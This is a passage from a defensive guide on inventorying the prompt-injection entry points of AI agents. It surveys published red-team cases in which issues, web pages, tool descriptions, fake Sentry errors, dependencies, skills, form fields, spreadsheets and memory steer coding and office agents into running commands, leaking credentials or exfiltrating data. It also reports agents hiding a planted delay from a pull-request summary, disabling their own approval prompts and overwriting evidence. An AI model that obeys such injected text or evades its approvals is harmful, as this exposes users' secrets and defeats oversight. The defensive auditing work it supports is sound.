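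Attackers already post to public repositories in bulk. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) describes a campaign in which someone posted at least 83 issues, pull requests and comments to 61 repositories, most of them within 43 minutes on 1 September. The posts hid shell commands aimed at ordinary build scripts, which don't involve a model, and the security company Radware found evidence that the commands ran in two cases. *Campaign Concluded*, which is unsigned and therefore a weaker source, covers an earlier campaign against build systems. In that campaign, the attacker stole a token with write access from one repository, but Claude Code recognised and refused the injection in another. A sensible list of entry points would also include ordinary scripts that read issues, since they often run on the same server as the agent.

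### Fetched pages and link previews

The text on a web page can come from its owner, anyone who can comment on it or edit it, and anyone who later acquires the domain. If the agent has a search tool, it can read sites that nobody on the team chose. Maloyan and Namiot name two techniques for attacking through web pages: getting malicious pages to rank well in searches and tampering with a product's official documentation. Tampering is harder to guard against because limiting the agent to well-known documentation sites would not block it.

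A web page can also change between the time someone checks it and the time the agent reads it, so the list should record the site and who controls it.

Link previews are easy to overlook. When a chat program or issue tracker expands a link, it adds a title and short description that the linked page's owner wrote. An agent that reads the thread then receives text from a site it never visited. Any link previews in the logs need their own row because the person who posted the link may not have written the preview.

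A web page can reach an agent that has no browsing tool. Forever's researchers point out that a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click or permission, and the AGENTS.md file could have arrived that way. If it did, the website gained the right to run programs as the user, and the list of entry points would have needed a row for Downloads, which most people don't consider part of a project. The simplest precaution is not to start agents in that folder.

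### Tool descriptions, tool results and error trackers

A connected tool gives the model a description of what the tool does and how to call it, and results that contain whatever the tool has looked up. Different people often write the description and the results, so each needs its own row.

Whoever runs a tool's server writes the tool's description and can change it after the team has approved the tool. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* relays a hypothetical example from Microsoft about an agent that handles invoices. A third-party server keeps the name and summary that users see but alters the description so that the agent attaches unpaid invoice data to a routine call. Invariant Labs, a security company, has demonstrated something similar with a tool that supposedly fetched user data. Its description included instructions for the agent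 to read the developer's cloud credentials first and send them with the request. A team can save the full description when it approves a tool and compare it with the current one at each audit.

Tool results are harder to judge because a trustworthy tool can return text written by a stranger. Sentry, for example, is a service that collects crash reports from running software. A website that uses it contains a public key, called a DSN, that visitors' browsers use to send in errors. Anyone can copy the key and submit an error report they wrote themselves. *Tenet’s ‘Agentjacking’ Attack Turns Sentry Errors Into Code Execution* (2026) notes that Sentry regards these keys as public by design. Most teams probably still think of their error tracker as an internal tool.

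Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) demonstrates an attack through Sentry's MCP server. Tenet sent Sentry fake errors formatted like its own advice on fixing a problem. When a developer asked an agent to deal with open errors, the agent read the fake one through the server and ran the command in it with the developer's full rights. The command could then access cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories. According to Muncaster's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (2026), agents ran the command even when instructed in their prompts to ignore untrusted data.

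Tenet's post reports a widely circulated figure of 2,388 exposed organisations, meaning organisations with a working public key. Forkast adds that 71 of them are among the million most popular websites. A working public key lets an outsider write to the tracker, but the organisation may not have an agent that reads it. The figure therefore counts entry points and is weak evidence of how many complete paths exist.

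Tenet also saw more than 100 agents, some of them at large companies, act on injected errors in what it calls controlled testing. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* gives the figure as more than 100 companies, not agents.

The third number, an 85% success rate, is the least reliable. Tenet's opening summary doesn't include it. Muncaster gives it as the rate across the most popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, while Forkast gives it for Claude Code alone. A team can reasonably conclude that the technique often worked in mid-2026, but not that it has an 85% chance of working on the team's own agent. Sentry has since added a content filter, which may have lowered the rate for the original wording but perhaps not for other wordings.

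The same reasoning applies to other monitoring tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* describes follow-up research by Tenet that used firewall logs and Datadog monitoring alerts as entry points. A web request log records whatever URL and user-agent name the visitor's software sent, so any visitor can put text into the context of an agent that reads the log to diagnose a fault.

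### Dependencies and build output

A dependency is a package of other people's code that a project uses. Agents read text from dependencies in places such as documentation, installation warnings and source code comments. A dependency can also write files, because its code runs during the build.

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes an attack of this kind that the company's red team simulated on Codex. The team built a harmless-looking Go library that wrote an AGENTS.md file into the project when it detected that it was running in a Codex environment. The developer had asked Codex only to change a greeting, but Codex read the new file and also added a five-minute delay to the program, with a comment meant to keep the delay out of the pull request summary. The attack thus gained the ability to change the project's code. Turning off the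 agent's internet access did not prevent this because the library was already in the environment.

OpenAI replied that the attack doesn't significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised dependency. This seems right for a library that ships with the product, because the library could have delayed the program by itself. It is less convincing for a test tool that never reaches customers, because a pull request from an agent the team trusts could carry the attacker's change into code that ships.

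NVIDIA's simulation also shows why a list based only on the repository's stored files is incomplete. The instruction file didn't exist until the build ran, so a reviewer who inspected the repository beforehand would not have found it. A context logged after the build would contain the file's text, and comparing the folder before and after the build would reveal the file. Any new or changed instruction file that no person wrote is reason to stop the session.

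### Plugins and skills

A skill is a set of written instructions for a kind of task, sometimes with scripts, and a plugin can bundle skills with tools and settings. Both come from marketplaces or public repositories. Skill and plugin authors can write to the agent's context and often supply code that it runs, so an untrustworthy author is a bigger problem than an untrustworthy commenter in an issue thread.

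Control of a skill or plugin may change after installation. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports research by AIR, which found that outsiders had taken control of 925 skills in active use from their original maintainers. These skills reached 134,000 agents, but that figure measures exposure, and the report gives no count of agents that did anything harmful. In a separate demonstration, a plugin built by AIR spread to more than 26,000 agents before it was removed. AIR also found a flaw in how four major agents lock a plugin to a reviewed version. The list should therefore name the current maintainer of each skill and plugin, and state whether updates install automatically.

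The privileges are sometimes wider than they look. Maloyan and Namiot note that a Claude Code skill could declare which types of tool it needed but not which files those tools could access. A code-review skill that asked to read files could therefore read any file the agent could, including one with passwords in it.

### Checking the list against a catalogue of attacks

Once the list exists, Maloyan and Namiot's survey is useful for finding gaps in it. The survey lists 42 attack techniques according to its abstract, but 31 according to its summary of contributions. Maloyan and Namiot sort attacks by how the text arrives, what form it takes and how it spreads. These categories overlap on purpose, since one attack can involve several of them, so they can't serve as the rows of an inventory.

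The catalogue's main contribution to the list is its scale of attackers, which runs from people who can only post content, to those who can also publish tools, skills or extensions, to those who can also intercept network traffic. Marking each item with one of these levels lets a team compare the answers to "who can write it?" across very different sources. The team will want to add a level for colleagues and another for people whose code already runs in the build.

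Some of the listed techniques use inputs that teams tend to forget, such as package manifests, third-party API documentation, and text inside screenshots or diagrams. Others involve a tool that imitates a familiar tool's name or changes its behaviour after approval. The part on spreading suggests a fourth question for each row: can the agent write to the item? For instance, until Microsoft patched it in August 2025, GitHub Copilot could turn off its own approval prompts by editing a project settings file.

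The catalogue covers non-malicious tools that return text written by strangers, including a case in which a planted issue reaches the agent through the GitHub MCP server. But its delivery categories don't mention error trackers or monitoring logs, so a team that relied on them alone could miss a source like Sentry. The catalogue also assumes that an attacker can reach the user's machine only through what the agent exposes. That assumption fails when a website saves a file to Downloads or a dependency writes an instruction file during the build.

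## Listing imported files, data bindings and memory that return text later

Customers may have written much of the text in a team's customer database, through a form that nobody connects with the team's AI agent. An inventory built from the agent's tools will probably include the database but list staff as the people who can write to it. Stored text is easy to miss because one person imports it, another runs the system that stores it, and an agent reads it for a third person weeks later. The record of its outside origin often disappears along the way.

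Support tickets are a common example. Many companies automatically copy customers' emailed support requests from Zendesk into Jira, where developers keep their tasks, so anyone who can email the support address can create a Jira ticket. In Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, a 2025 demonstration, a researcher asked the code editor Cursor to handle a malicious ticket. Cursor refused at first, but after some rewording it found a secret token in the repository and leaked it. One way to send the token out was to put it in a comment on the ticket, which a two-way connection would copy back to Zendesk.

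Cursor's developers replied that users should connect only to servers that provide trusted content. Most teams would trust Jira, as they would their error tracker, so auditors have to check where Jira's text comes from.

### One customer's remark, from form to prompt

Suppose the small team has a feedback form with a free-text box, and an agent that writes a monthly report.

1. A customer types a remark into the box. The form service stores it with the customer's email address.
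2. A colleague exports the month's answers as a CSV file, a plain-text table with commas between the columns. She leaves out the addresses for privacy.
3. She imports the file into the customer database, which records her as the creator of the new rows.
4. A binding in the report template fills the slot for "remarks this month" with whatever the column now contains.
5. An agent with a mail tool receives the filled template, writes the report and emails it to the sales team.

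The colleague checked that the columns lined up, and whoever reviewed the template saw a slot that looked harmless. Neither was careless, but the agent's prompt now contains a stranger's text with only a colleague's name attached. The binding may also have given the text more authority. If the agent had looked up the remark with a tool, the harness would have tagged it as tool output, but a filled template usually arrives as part of the user's request.

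If the remark contains instructions about what to email and to whom, and the model follows them, the customer can use the mail tool and any data the agent can read. The session log doesn't show how this happened, because it starts at step 5. The inventory entry for this database column should therefore list anyone who can open the form under "who can write it?"

Researchers have found very similar paths in commercial products. *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data* (Apostol, 2025) describes one that starts at a public sales enquiry form. Noma Security showed that text entered in the form's description field could stay in the customer database until an employee asked Salesforce's agent to process the enquiry. The agent would then leak customer records. According to Varonis, a security company, the field accepts up to 42,000 characters, far more than a sales enquiry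 needs.

Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports two more cases. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, text from a SharePoint form could make an agent email customer data to an attacker. In Salesforce's product, a public form led an agent to return customer records by email. Capsule Security found both flaws, according to the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026), and both companies have released patches.

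Researchers found all of these, and none has a known victim. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) gives Microsoft's status for the Copilot Studio flaw as "Not Exploited". Varonis calls the earlier Salesforce flaw "actively exploitable", which only means that an attacker could have used it.

### Formula injection and spreadsheet assistants

CSV files have a separate, well-known security problem, and developers who have dealt with it may think they have dealt with this one too. Spreadsheet programs treat a cell that begins with an equals sign, and sometimes a plus, minus or at sign, as a formula. An attacker can type a formula into a web form, and when somebody opens the exported file, the program may run it. The usual defence is to escape such cells, for example by adding an apostrophe so that the program displays the formula as text.

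Escaping a cell with an apostrophe doesn't help against prompt injection, because a model still reads the words in the cell. An injected instruction can also be an ordinary sentence, which the escaping code doesn't change. A filter for suspicious sentences wouldn't reliably stop a formula either. A team that imports CSV files should list formula injection and prompt injection as separate paths, one ending in the spreadsheet program and the other in the agent's tools.

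These paths can combine if the agent writes formulas. PromptArmor's *CellShock* describes a November 2025 demonstration on a test version of Claude for Excel. A user copied a table of industry statistics into a workbook that also held a confidential financial model. The table contained hidden instructions, and when the user asked for a chart, Claude wrote a formula that fetched an image from the attacker's server. The image's web address included figures from the financial model, so requesting the image sent those figures to the attacker. Escaping the table on import could not have caught this formula, because Claude wrote it after the import.

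Excel can warn people before a workbook contacts an outside service, but it showed no warning because the user had created the workbook on their own computer. In effect, Excel trusted the pasted outside table as much as the workbook itself. *Is Claude for Excel Safe?* quotes Anthropic's advice to use the product only with trusted spreadsheets. That advice is of limited use because a workbook can no longer be trusted once someone pastes in a table from the web.

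Claude sometimes also removed the evidence. It checked the cell before the image had loaded, treated the missing image as an error, and replaced it with an ordinary chart. Anyone who investigated the finished workbook would have found only the chart, so auditors should read logs of the agent's edits as well as the resulting file.

PromptArmor has since repeated the attack on other products. Its report *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* describes an assistant that inserted a similar formula without asking for approval. Ramp fixed the flaw on 16 March 2026. In its May 2026 report, *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks*, injected text in one imported sheet made the assistant run an outside script with the permissions the user had granted to the extension. The script copied the open workbook, found a link in it to another, and continued until it had copied twelve, even though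 the user had turned off automatic edits. OpenAI released a fix at the end of May.

With twelve workbooks involved, an inventory that listed only the open file as exposed would have greatly underestimated how far the path reached. The account column therefore has to cover everything the extension can open.

PromptArmor's general guide, *AI in Excel and Google Sheets*, is useful for finding imports. Besides CSV files, it lists exports from ticketing and personnel systems, tables scraped from websites, templates from suppliers, and integrations that turn each incoming email into a row. The email integrations deserve particular attention because nobody imports the data by hand, so no colleague will remember them when the team asks about imports. PromptArmor sells monitoring for this kind of risk, and its spreadsheet cases are demonstrations, not attacks on real victims.

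### Documents with text that readers don't see

The instructions in PromptArmor's demonstrations were the same colour as the background. The guide also mentions one-pixel type and unused columns. Someone who looks over the file before importing it will see nothing wrong.

Similar tricks work in other formats because an agent often reads a document through a converter that extracts the text and ignores how it looks. A PDF can contain white text or text underneath a picture. Office files can contain comments, speaker notes, tracked changes and hidden sheets, which some converters include and others drop. A model that accepts images can read faint or tiny lettering that a person would overlook. When Anthropic let users upload files and images to the Claude for Excel chat, PromptArmor counted this as a new route for prompt injection.

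Auditors should run a few real documents through the agent's converter and read the output. If it contains text that isn't visible on the page, they should note that in the row for that document type. They should also record the converter's name there, because a new version may extract different parts.

### Databases read with more rights than the writer had

The clearest database example is a demonstration by General Analysis on Supabase, a database service popular with people who build software with AI. Willison (2025) describes the attack in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A customer files a support ticket that contains instructions for an AI agent. When a developer later asks Cursor to list the latest tickets, the agent follows those instructions, reads a private table of access tokens and posts its contents as a reply the customer can see.

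The database had row-level security, a set of rules about which rows each account may use. Pomerium, another security vendor, describes what each account could do. The customer could only create a ticket and add messages to it. The support staff could read and answer tickets but couldn't access the private table. The developer's agent connected under a service account that those rules don't restrict. The same ticket was therefore fairly harmless when support staff read it but dangerous when the agent did, so the list needs a separate entry for each reader of a store, rather than one entry per store.

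Supabase objects in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that its connector doesn't bypass row-level security, although it may run under an account with higher privileges. The distinction hardly matters for an audit, because the agent could read the table either way. Supabase also said that no customer had reported a leak through the connector as of September 2025, so this leak too is only a demonstration.

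Supabase tried wrapping query results in warnings not to follow any instructions inside, and experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. Both reduced the risk without eliminating it. Willison points out that read-only access prevents the agent from posting the stolen data back to the ticket. The agent can still read the ticket, though, and if it can also fetch web pages or send mail, it has other ways to get data out.

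Supabase's main advice is to give agents a development or staging database instead of production data. This works well if the team fills that database with invented records. A copy of production would still contain the customers' tickets, and replacing names and addresses won't remove an instruction from a ticket's free-text field.

### Prompt templates and search indexes

To find data bindings, an auditor has to search the team's prompt templates, scheduled reports and dashboards for slots, and trace each slot to the field that fills it. Printing a few filled prompts helps, because a slot called "product notes" may draw on a column that suppliers can edit. A binding also picks up every later change to the field, so a one-off review of its contents doesn't cover text added afterward.

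Text from a retrieval index is harder to trace. The index stores documents in short pieces, and when somebody asks a question, the system adds to the prompt the pieces closest in meaning to the question. No person chooses these pieces, and they may arrive without the title or author of the original document. NVIDIA advises teams to consider anyone who has ever had write access to the sources. For a wiki, that includes former contractors and anyone who could edit before the team tightened the permissions, as well as current editors. NVIDIA also warns that an attacker can plant text in wikis and code repositories that an index is likely to copy.

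The index is a second copy, so if someone deletes a malicious page from the wiki, the agent may still receive pieces of it until the index is rebuilt.

### Summaries, memory and notes between agents

Agents also create stored text themselves, such as summaries of long sessions, facts about the user, or notes for another agent. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that misstates where a user wants invoices sent. The memory system may save this as a user preference. In a later session, the agent then mistakes it for the user's own wish and applies it to every invoice, long after the email has left the context.

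Studies disagree about how easily outside text gets into memory. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex with four models and found it difficult to use outside content to make the agents overwrite their own memory files. However, text already in those files could influence the current session and later ones. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content induced ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to store false memories about the user.

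The kind of memory involved probably explains the difference. Gadgil and colleagues studied instruction and knowledge files in a project folder, and suspect that the agents treat these as more privileged. They tried to get text into the files only in an initial exploration, so a more determined attacker might do better. The assistants in *Hidden in Memory* had a feature for saving facts about the user.

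Yang and colleagues studied systems that write to memory automatically after every session. The saved record includes tool results, so outside text can enter memory without the agent deciding to remember it. The researchers put a malicious instruction into a single tool result and followed it through later sessions. All five memory systems tested were susceptible, though to very different degrees, and tailoring the text to the system raised the success rate by roughly 2 to 31%. The agents handled office, travel and banking tasks, so the figures don't carry over directly to coding. The inventory should note what triggers a write to each memory, whether a user request, a choice by the agent, or the end of a session.

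Planted instructions can remain a risk after a model refuses them. Vaughan (2026), summarising *Bad Memory*, notes that the most capable models refused the planted instructions but left them in the file. If a colleague opens the project with a weaker model, that model may follow them.

Memory tampering has been found in real use as well as in demonstrations. Gadgil and colleagues cite a Snyk report that malicious skills in ClawHub, a public marketplace, altered agents' memory files to gain a lasting foothold. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts that 31 companies had used to try to plant promotional messages in assistants' memories. The companies hid the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking a button opened the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary that also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

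The text arrived as the user's own request, so a filter on web pages and tool results would have missed it. Microsoft counted attempts and says their effect varied between assistants and over time, so nobody knows how many memories they changed. The motive was marketing, but someone could use the same method to make an assistant recommend a particular software package to a developer. Microsoft adds that an assistant that has learned to trust a website may also trust the comments on it.

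Cisco demonstrated a more serious attack on Claude Code. Gadgil and colleagues describe how a malicious npm package changed the memory file that applied to all of a user's projects, along with a setting that runs when the user submits a prompt. Cisco reports that the agent then recommended insecure ways to store passwords and keys, without a warning. If the developer follows that advice, the attack can do harm even if the agent never calls a tool. Since version 2.1.50, Claude Code no longer puts user memories in the system prompt. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, by one of the Cisco researchers, calls this the right fix for that attack path but asks how many other tools still treat memory and summaries as trusted by default.

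In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Idan Habler of Cisco explains that one poisoned entry can spread to other users and to subagents, which do part of a main agent's work. Plans, review comments and handover notes that agents write for each other therefore belong on the list. Their writers include everyone whose text was in the agent's context when it wrote them, so entering only "the agent" in the column for who can write them would hide the outside source.

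### Six questions for each store

For every place that keeps text, the team should ask who can write to it, who reads it, with what privilege, how long the text stays, whether anything records its origin, and whether the team can purge it. For the example team, the answers might look like this:

| Store | Who can write | Who reads it, and with what privilege | How long text stays | Origin recorded? | Can the team purge it? |
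|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remarks column in the customer database | Anyone who can open the form | The report agent, which can query all customers and send mail | Until someone deletes the row | No, only the colleague who imported it | Yes, if the rows show which import they came from |
| Support tickets copied into the task tracker | Anyone who can email support | The coding agent, with the developer's rights | Indefinitely | In the support system but not in the tracker | Yes, but separately in each system |
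| Search index of the wiki | Anyone who has ever had edit rights | The coding agent, with the developer's rights | Until the next rebuild | The page, but not who wrote the passage | Yes, by deleting the page and rebuilding |
| The agent's memory | Anyone whose text the agent has read | Every later session, with the developer's rights | Until someone edits it | No | Only by going through the entries |

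People tend to say too readily that a store records where its text came from, because most systems record something. A database may, for example, name the person who imported a record instead of the person who wrote it. An auditor can test a store better by picking a few records and trying to find out who originally wrote each one. If that requires searching another department's export files, the store should be counted as not recording origin. For a new import, the easiest fix is to add a column that says where the text came from. Every later copy has to keep that column, and the data binding has to pass it on or at least check it.

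Some research systems record where an agent's stored text came from. *MemLineage* (2026) tracks what each memory entry was derived from so that software can block sensitive actions that derive from untrusted text. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and Tang (2026) save origin labels with the stored content because the labels would otherwise be lost when a session ends. Ordinary defences against prompt injection cover memory poisoning only partly, according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026).

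Text that stays longer is riskier because an entry that loads in every session can influence the agent many times. An expiry date suits material that is useful only briefly, such as summaries of closed issues, but not coding conventions, which the team wants the agent to remember.

Yang and colleagues distinguish persistence, where the original entry stays in memory and returns, from propagation, where later sessions write new entries that contain the same instruction. If an agent acts on a stored instruction, the record of that session may also go into memory, with no link to the first entry. Deleting the original then leaves the newer entries in place. A team that can't tell which entries came from the original would do better to restore the whole memory from a copy made before the text arrived. This requires keeping dated copies, and it also loses the useful notes the agent has saved since.

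## Tracing paths from entry points to privileged actions

The team also needs to list the privileged actions, then work out which entry points can lead to each one. A small team can do most of this on paper. Software can help with parts of it, though less than the published scores suggest.

### Listing the privileged actions

The team can list the privileged actions using the tools and credentials it has already recorded for each agent. Cai and colleagues sort these actions into five groups, which the team can use as a checklist: running code, sending web requests, sending email, writing files, and changing business systems such as ticket trackers and code repositories.

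A shell covers most of these groups. An agent with a shell and a developer's access token can push code even if it has no dedicated tool for pushing.

Tool descriptions are a poor guide to what a tool can do. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 53 reported vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers. In 81% of the vulnerabilities, untrusted input could reach a sensitive operation inside the tool's own code. One server had a tool described only as converting a web page to Markdown. The tool would fetch any address it received, so an attacker who influenced the model could make the tool request private pages from inside the server's network. The developers later added a check for private addresses, but a user pointed out that it could be bypassed. The auditing team should list this tool's action as "request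 any address the server can reach".

### Drawing the matrix

Suppose the small team runs three agents. A sorting agent on the build server reads new issues and can only add labels from a fixed list. A coding agent on a laptop has a shell and the developer's token. A report agent can query customer records and send mail.

Two of these agents also read each other's output. The coding agent adds a line to a changelog for every issue it fixes, and the report agent quotes the changelog in its monthly report. The report agent saves each report to the team's wiki, which the coding agent searches.

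The team puts entry points in the rows and privileged actions in the columns:

| Entry point | Run a command | Push code | Email customer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue titles, read by the sorting job | No, it can only set labels | No, it can only set labels | No, it can only set labels |
| Issue comments, read by the coding agent | Direct | Direct | Through the changelog |
| Error tracker events, read by the coding agent | Direct | Direct | Through the changelog |
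| Customer remarks, read by the report agent | Through the wiki | Through the wiki | Direct |

Four of the nine paths run through storage. A team that looked at one session at a time would find only the other five. It would probably conclude that customers' remarks can't affect the code, because the agent that reads them has no shell.

To find the joins through storage, the team follows the same procedure for each row:

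1. Write down every agent that reads the entry point.
2. List every place where those agents save text, including files, tickets, wikis and memory.
3. Add any agent that reads one of those places.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no new agents turn up.

The auditor traces a path to every privileged action open to any agent on the final list. For customer remarks, the procedure starts with the report agent and adds the coding agent because of the wiki. It stops there because the changelog only leads back to the report agent.

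Ordinary programs and people can also connect two sessions. In the attack on Cline's build system, a shared cache that no model needed to read linked the issue-sorting job to the publishing credentials. A colleague who imports a CSV file links the form to the database in the same way.

The team should strike a pair only if no agent or program that the text can reach has the tool or credential for the action. They shouldn't strike it because they expect the model to refuse or because the developer has to approve the action. An approval dialog is a barrier on a path, and the team still has to judge how well it works. They should record the reason in each struck cell, as in the table, so that anyone who later gives the sorting job a shell can see that the job's whole row needs another look.

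With 20 entry points and eight actions, the matrix has 160 cells, which is a lot to fill in by hand. Entry points can share a row if the same agents read them under the same accounts and equally untrusted people can write to them.

### Taint analysis, and what a model does to it

Programmers already do this kind of tracing with taint analysis, which marks data from an untrusted source as tainted and follows it through a program. If the program copies text from a web form into a variable, the variable becomes tainted, and so does any longer string that includes it. The analysis reports when tainted data reaches a sensitive operation, such as a database query, without passing a check that makes it safe. It can be static, using only the code, or dynamic, tracking the data as the program runs.

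Tracing a path from an entry point to a privileged action depends on knowing which values go into which others. In an ordinary program the code determines this, but a model's answer can depend on anything in its context, and a log doesn't show which part of the context produced which words. An auditor can treat everything the model writes as tainted once any outside text has entered the context. This misses very little but soon marks almost everything the agent does. The alternative is to search each tool call for words from the outside text, which fails when the model paraphrases. For example, a comment asking for a weaker password rule could lead to a code change that shares no words with it.

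Cai and colleagues divide the flows an auditor has to find into three kinds. In *explicit content propagation*, content from the outside text appears in the tool call, perhaps reworded. In their example, a research agent reads a web page containing a patient's medical note and a hidden request to include the note in different words. The agent's memo then gives the patient's diagnosis and treatment without quoting the page.

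In *implicit control influence*, outside text changes whether the agent calls a tool, or which tool it calls, although none of the text appears in the call. In the example, an agent normally passes its search results to a tool that runs code. One result claims that a compliance rule requires sending everything to an outside address first, and the agent does so. It sends its own research, so comparing that with the malicious search result would reveal nothing. However, the address appears in both the search result and the tool call, so a plain text search would find it. A purer case would be a comment that calls a bug urgent and so leads the agent to push a fix without running the tests.

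This kind of influence is also a reason to recheck the row for the sorting job. If the label "ready to fix" automatically starts the coding agent, a stranger's issue title can help decide when that agent runs and on what, even though a label from a fixed list can't carry a sentence.

The last kind, *asynchronous provenance reuse*, is delayed reinjection. In the example, an agent saves a confidential financial forecast from a document to its memory and writes the figures into a report three days later. This kind overlaps with the other two because the stored text still has to appear in the tool call or influence it.

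### Testing NeuroTaint against FIDES

NeuroTaint, a program by Cai and colleagues, audits an agent's logs for all three kinds. Where it can, it adds a unique marker to outside text and looks for the marker in later tool calls. It also looks for shared strings of text and passages with similar meanings. If it finds none of these, it replaces the outside text in the agent's history with a neutral placeholder and prompts another model to predict whether the agent would still have made the call. This prediction is only a guess. Running the agent again without the outside text would give better evidence but cost more.

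The comparison was with FIDES, which *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduced to prevent attacks while an agent works. FIDES labels data and applies fixed rules to tool calls based on those labels. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that such systems usually label data as trusted or untrusted and as public or secret. A rule might forbid running a command that depends on untrusted data. FIDES can also keep untrusted text out of the context of the model that plans the agent's steps, so one web page doesn't taint every later decision.

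Cai and colleagues wrote 400 test scenarios across 20 agent frameworks, the software that developers build agents with. In half of them, outside text was meant to reach or influence a privileged action, and in the other half it wasn't. NeuroTaint flagged 187 of the 200 real flows and raised 16 false alarms. Its precision, the share of its flags that were right, was 187/203, or 0.921. Its recall, the share of real flows that it flagged, was 187/200, or 0.935. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high:

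F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives 0.928 for NeuroTaint. FIDES found 108 of the real flows and raised 106 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.522.

The gap between NeuroTaint and FIDES is less impressive than it looks, because FIDES was a weak baseline on this test. A program that flagged every scenario would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.667. NeuroTaint clearly beats that, but FIDES doesn't.

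Part of the reason is that the benchmark doesn't suit FIDES. It counts a flag as a mistake if outside text was present but had no effect on the action, whereas a system built to block attacks may reasonably treat that situation as too risky. FIDES also flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. That looks more like trouble connecting it to those frameworks than a flaw in its method, but leaving them out raises its F1 only to about 0.58.

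The same people built the benchmark and NeuroTaint, and they designed the scenarios around the three kinds of flow that NeuroTaint checks for. However, they finalized the labels before comparing the two programs, and two of them reviewed every scenario template. The programs scored almost the same on two older benchmarks, which test only whether the agent did something unsafe. Both scored above 0.99 on InjecAgent and 0.760 on part of ToolEmu.

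The results by scenario type are more useful to an auditor than the overall score. NeuroTaint found the flow in 28 of the 30 scenarios where it crossed from one session or agent to another, while FIDES found it in five, which supports saving origin labels with stored text. But NeuroTaint also wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the agent's output only shared a topic with the outside text. A coding agent that fixes a bug from a public issue will nearly always write about the issue's topic, so a team running NeuroTaint on its own logs should expect many false alarms.

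The main test used GPT-4.1-mini as the agent, which is now a weak model. With Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547. Cai and colleagues think this is partly because stronger models stop some attacks before any privileged action, which leaves less to detect. The benchmark still counts those scenarios as real flows, so the lower recall includes attacks the agent stopped as well as flows NeuroTaint missed.

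### Reading the code

Ordinary code analysis works better on the last part of a path, from the model's tool call to its effect on the machine, because that part is conventional software. For a team that uses a ready-made coding agent, the relevant code is mostly the team's own tools, scripts and MCP servers.

*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a free scanner for Python agent code and MCP configuration files. It checks for model or user input that reaches dangerous functions, exposed passwords and keys, and tools with access to too many files. It can also check a running MCP server's tool descriptions for planted instructions without running the tools. On 22 code samples with 42 known flaws, Agent Audit found 40 and raised six false alarms, while Semgrep, a general-purpose scanner, found 10. Some of this lead was to be expected, because Zhang and colleagues assembled the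 samples themselves and included ten MCP configuration flaws, none of which Semgrep detected.

Agent Audit follows data only within a single function. If one function receives the model's text and passes it to another that runs it, the scanner can lose track of the text. In JavaScript and TypeScript, it only searches for suspicious patterns, which is a serious limit because many MCP servers use those languages. *AgentLens* (2026), which presents a competing tool, reports that Agent Audit found no validated vulnerabilities in Langflow, a program for building agents. The paper also notes that a problem found in the code may never occur when the agent runs.

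*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026), a much larger study released in October as a preprint without peer review, describes AgentSecGraph, a program that finds sensitive operations in a repository, such as commands, file writes and network requests. It works backwards from each operation to see whether input supplied by the agent could reach it and whether the code checks that input along the way. Suppose three tools contain an identical line that runs a command. One passes the agent's text to that line, another replaces the text with a fixed command, and the third accepts only commands on an approved list. A scanner that searched only for dangerous lines would report all three identically.

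In 67 public repositories, AgentSecGraph found 23,866 sensitive operations. It found evidence that 41.15% of them depend on input from the agent or from outside, and a possible guard for 12.88%. These percentages don't measure how much agent code is dangerous or protected. AgentSecGraph traces values only locally, so when it finds no dependency, the value may have come through code it couldn't follow. It found a dependency for 84% of file writes and under 2% of browser actions, a difference Cui attributes to the analyser and the sample of code. It recovered no information about privileges in this run, so the team would still need its own record of which account each agent uses.

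Cui separately reproduced 22 security-sensitive behaviours from 13 of the repositories. One was a confirmed vulnerability and one is pending disclosure. The other 20 had guards or limits on their use and didn't count as vulnerabilities under the tested conditions, which shows that reaching a powerful operation isn't enough to make a vulnerability. Cui didn't pick the 22 at random, so they can't be used to estimate a rate of one vulnerability in every 22 operations, or about 1,100 in the whole collection. Five language models helped decide which candidates to examine first, and Cui included a case only if its behaviour could be confirmed in a controlled test. Guards were also more common among the reproduced cases, at 20 of 22, compared with a possible guard for about one in eight operations overall, though the two counts use different standards of evidence.

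### Running the agents to see which paths are real

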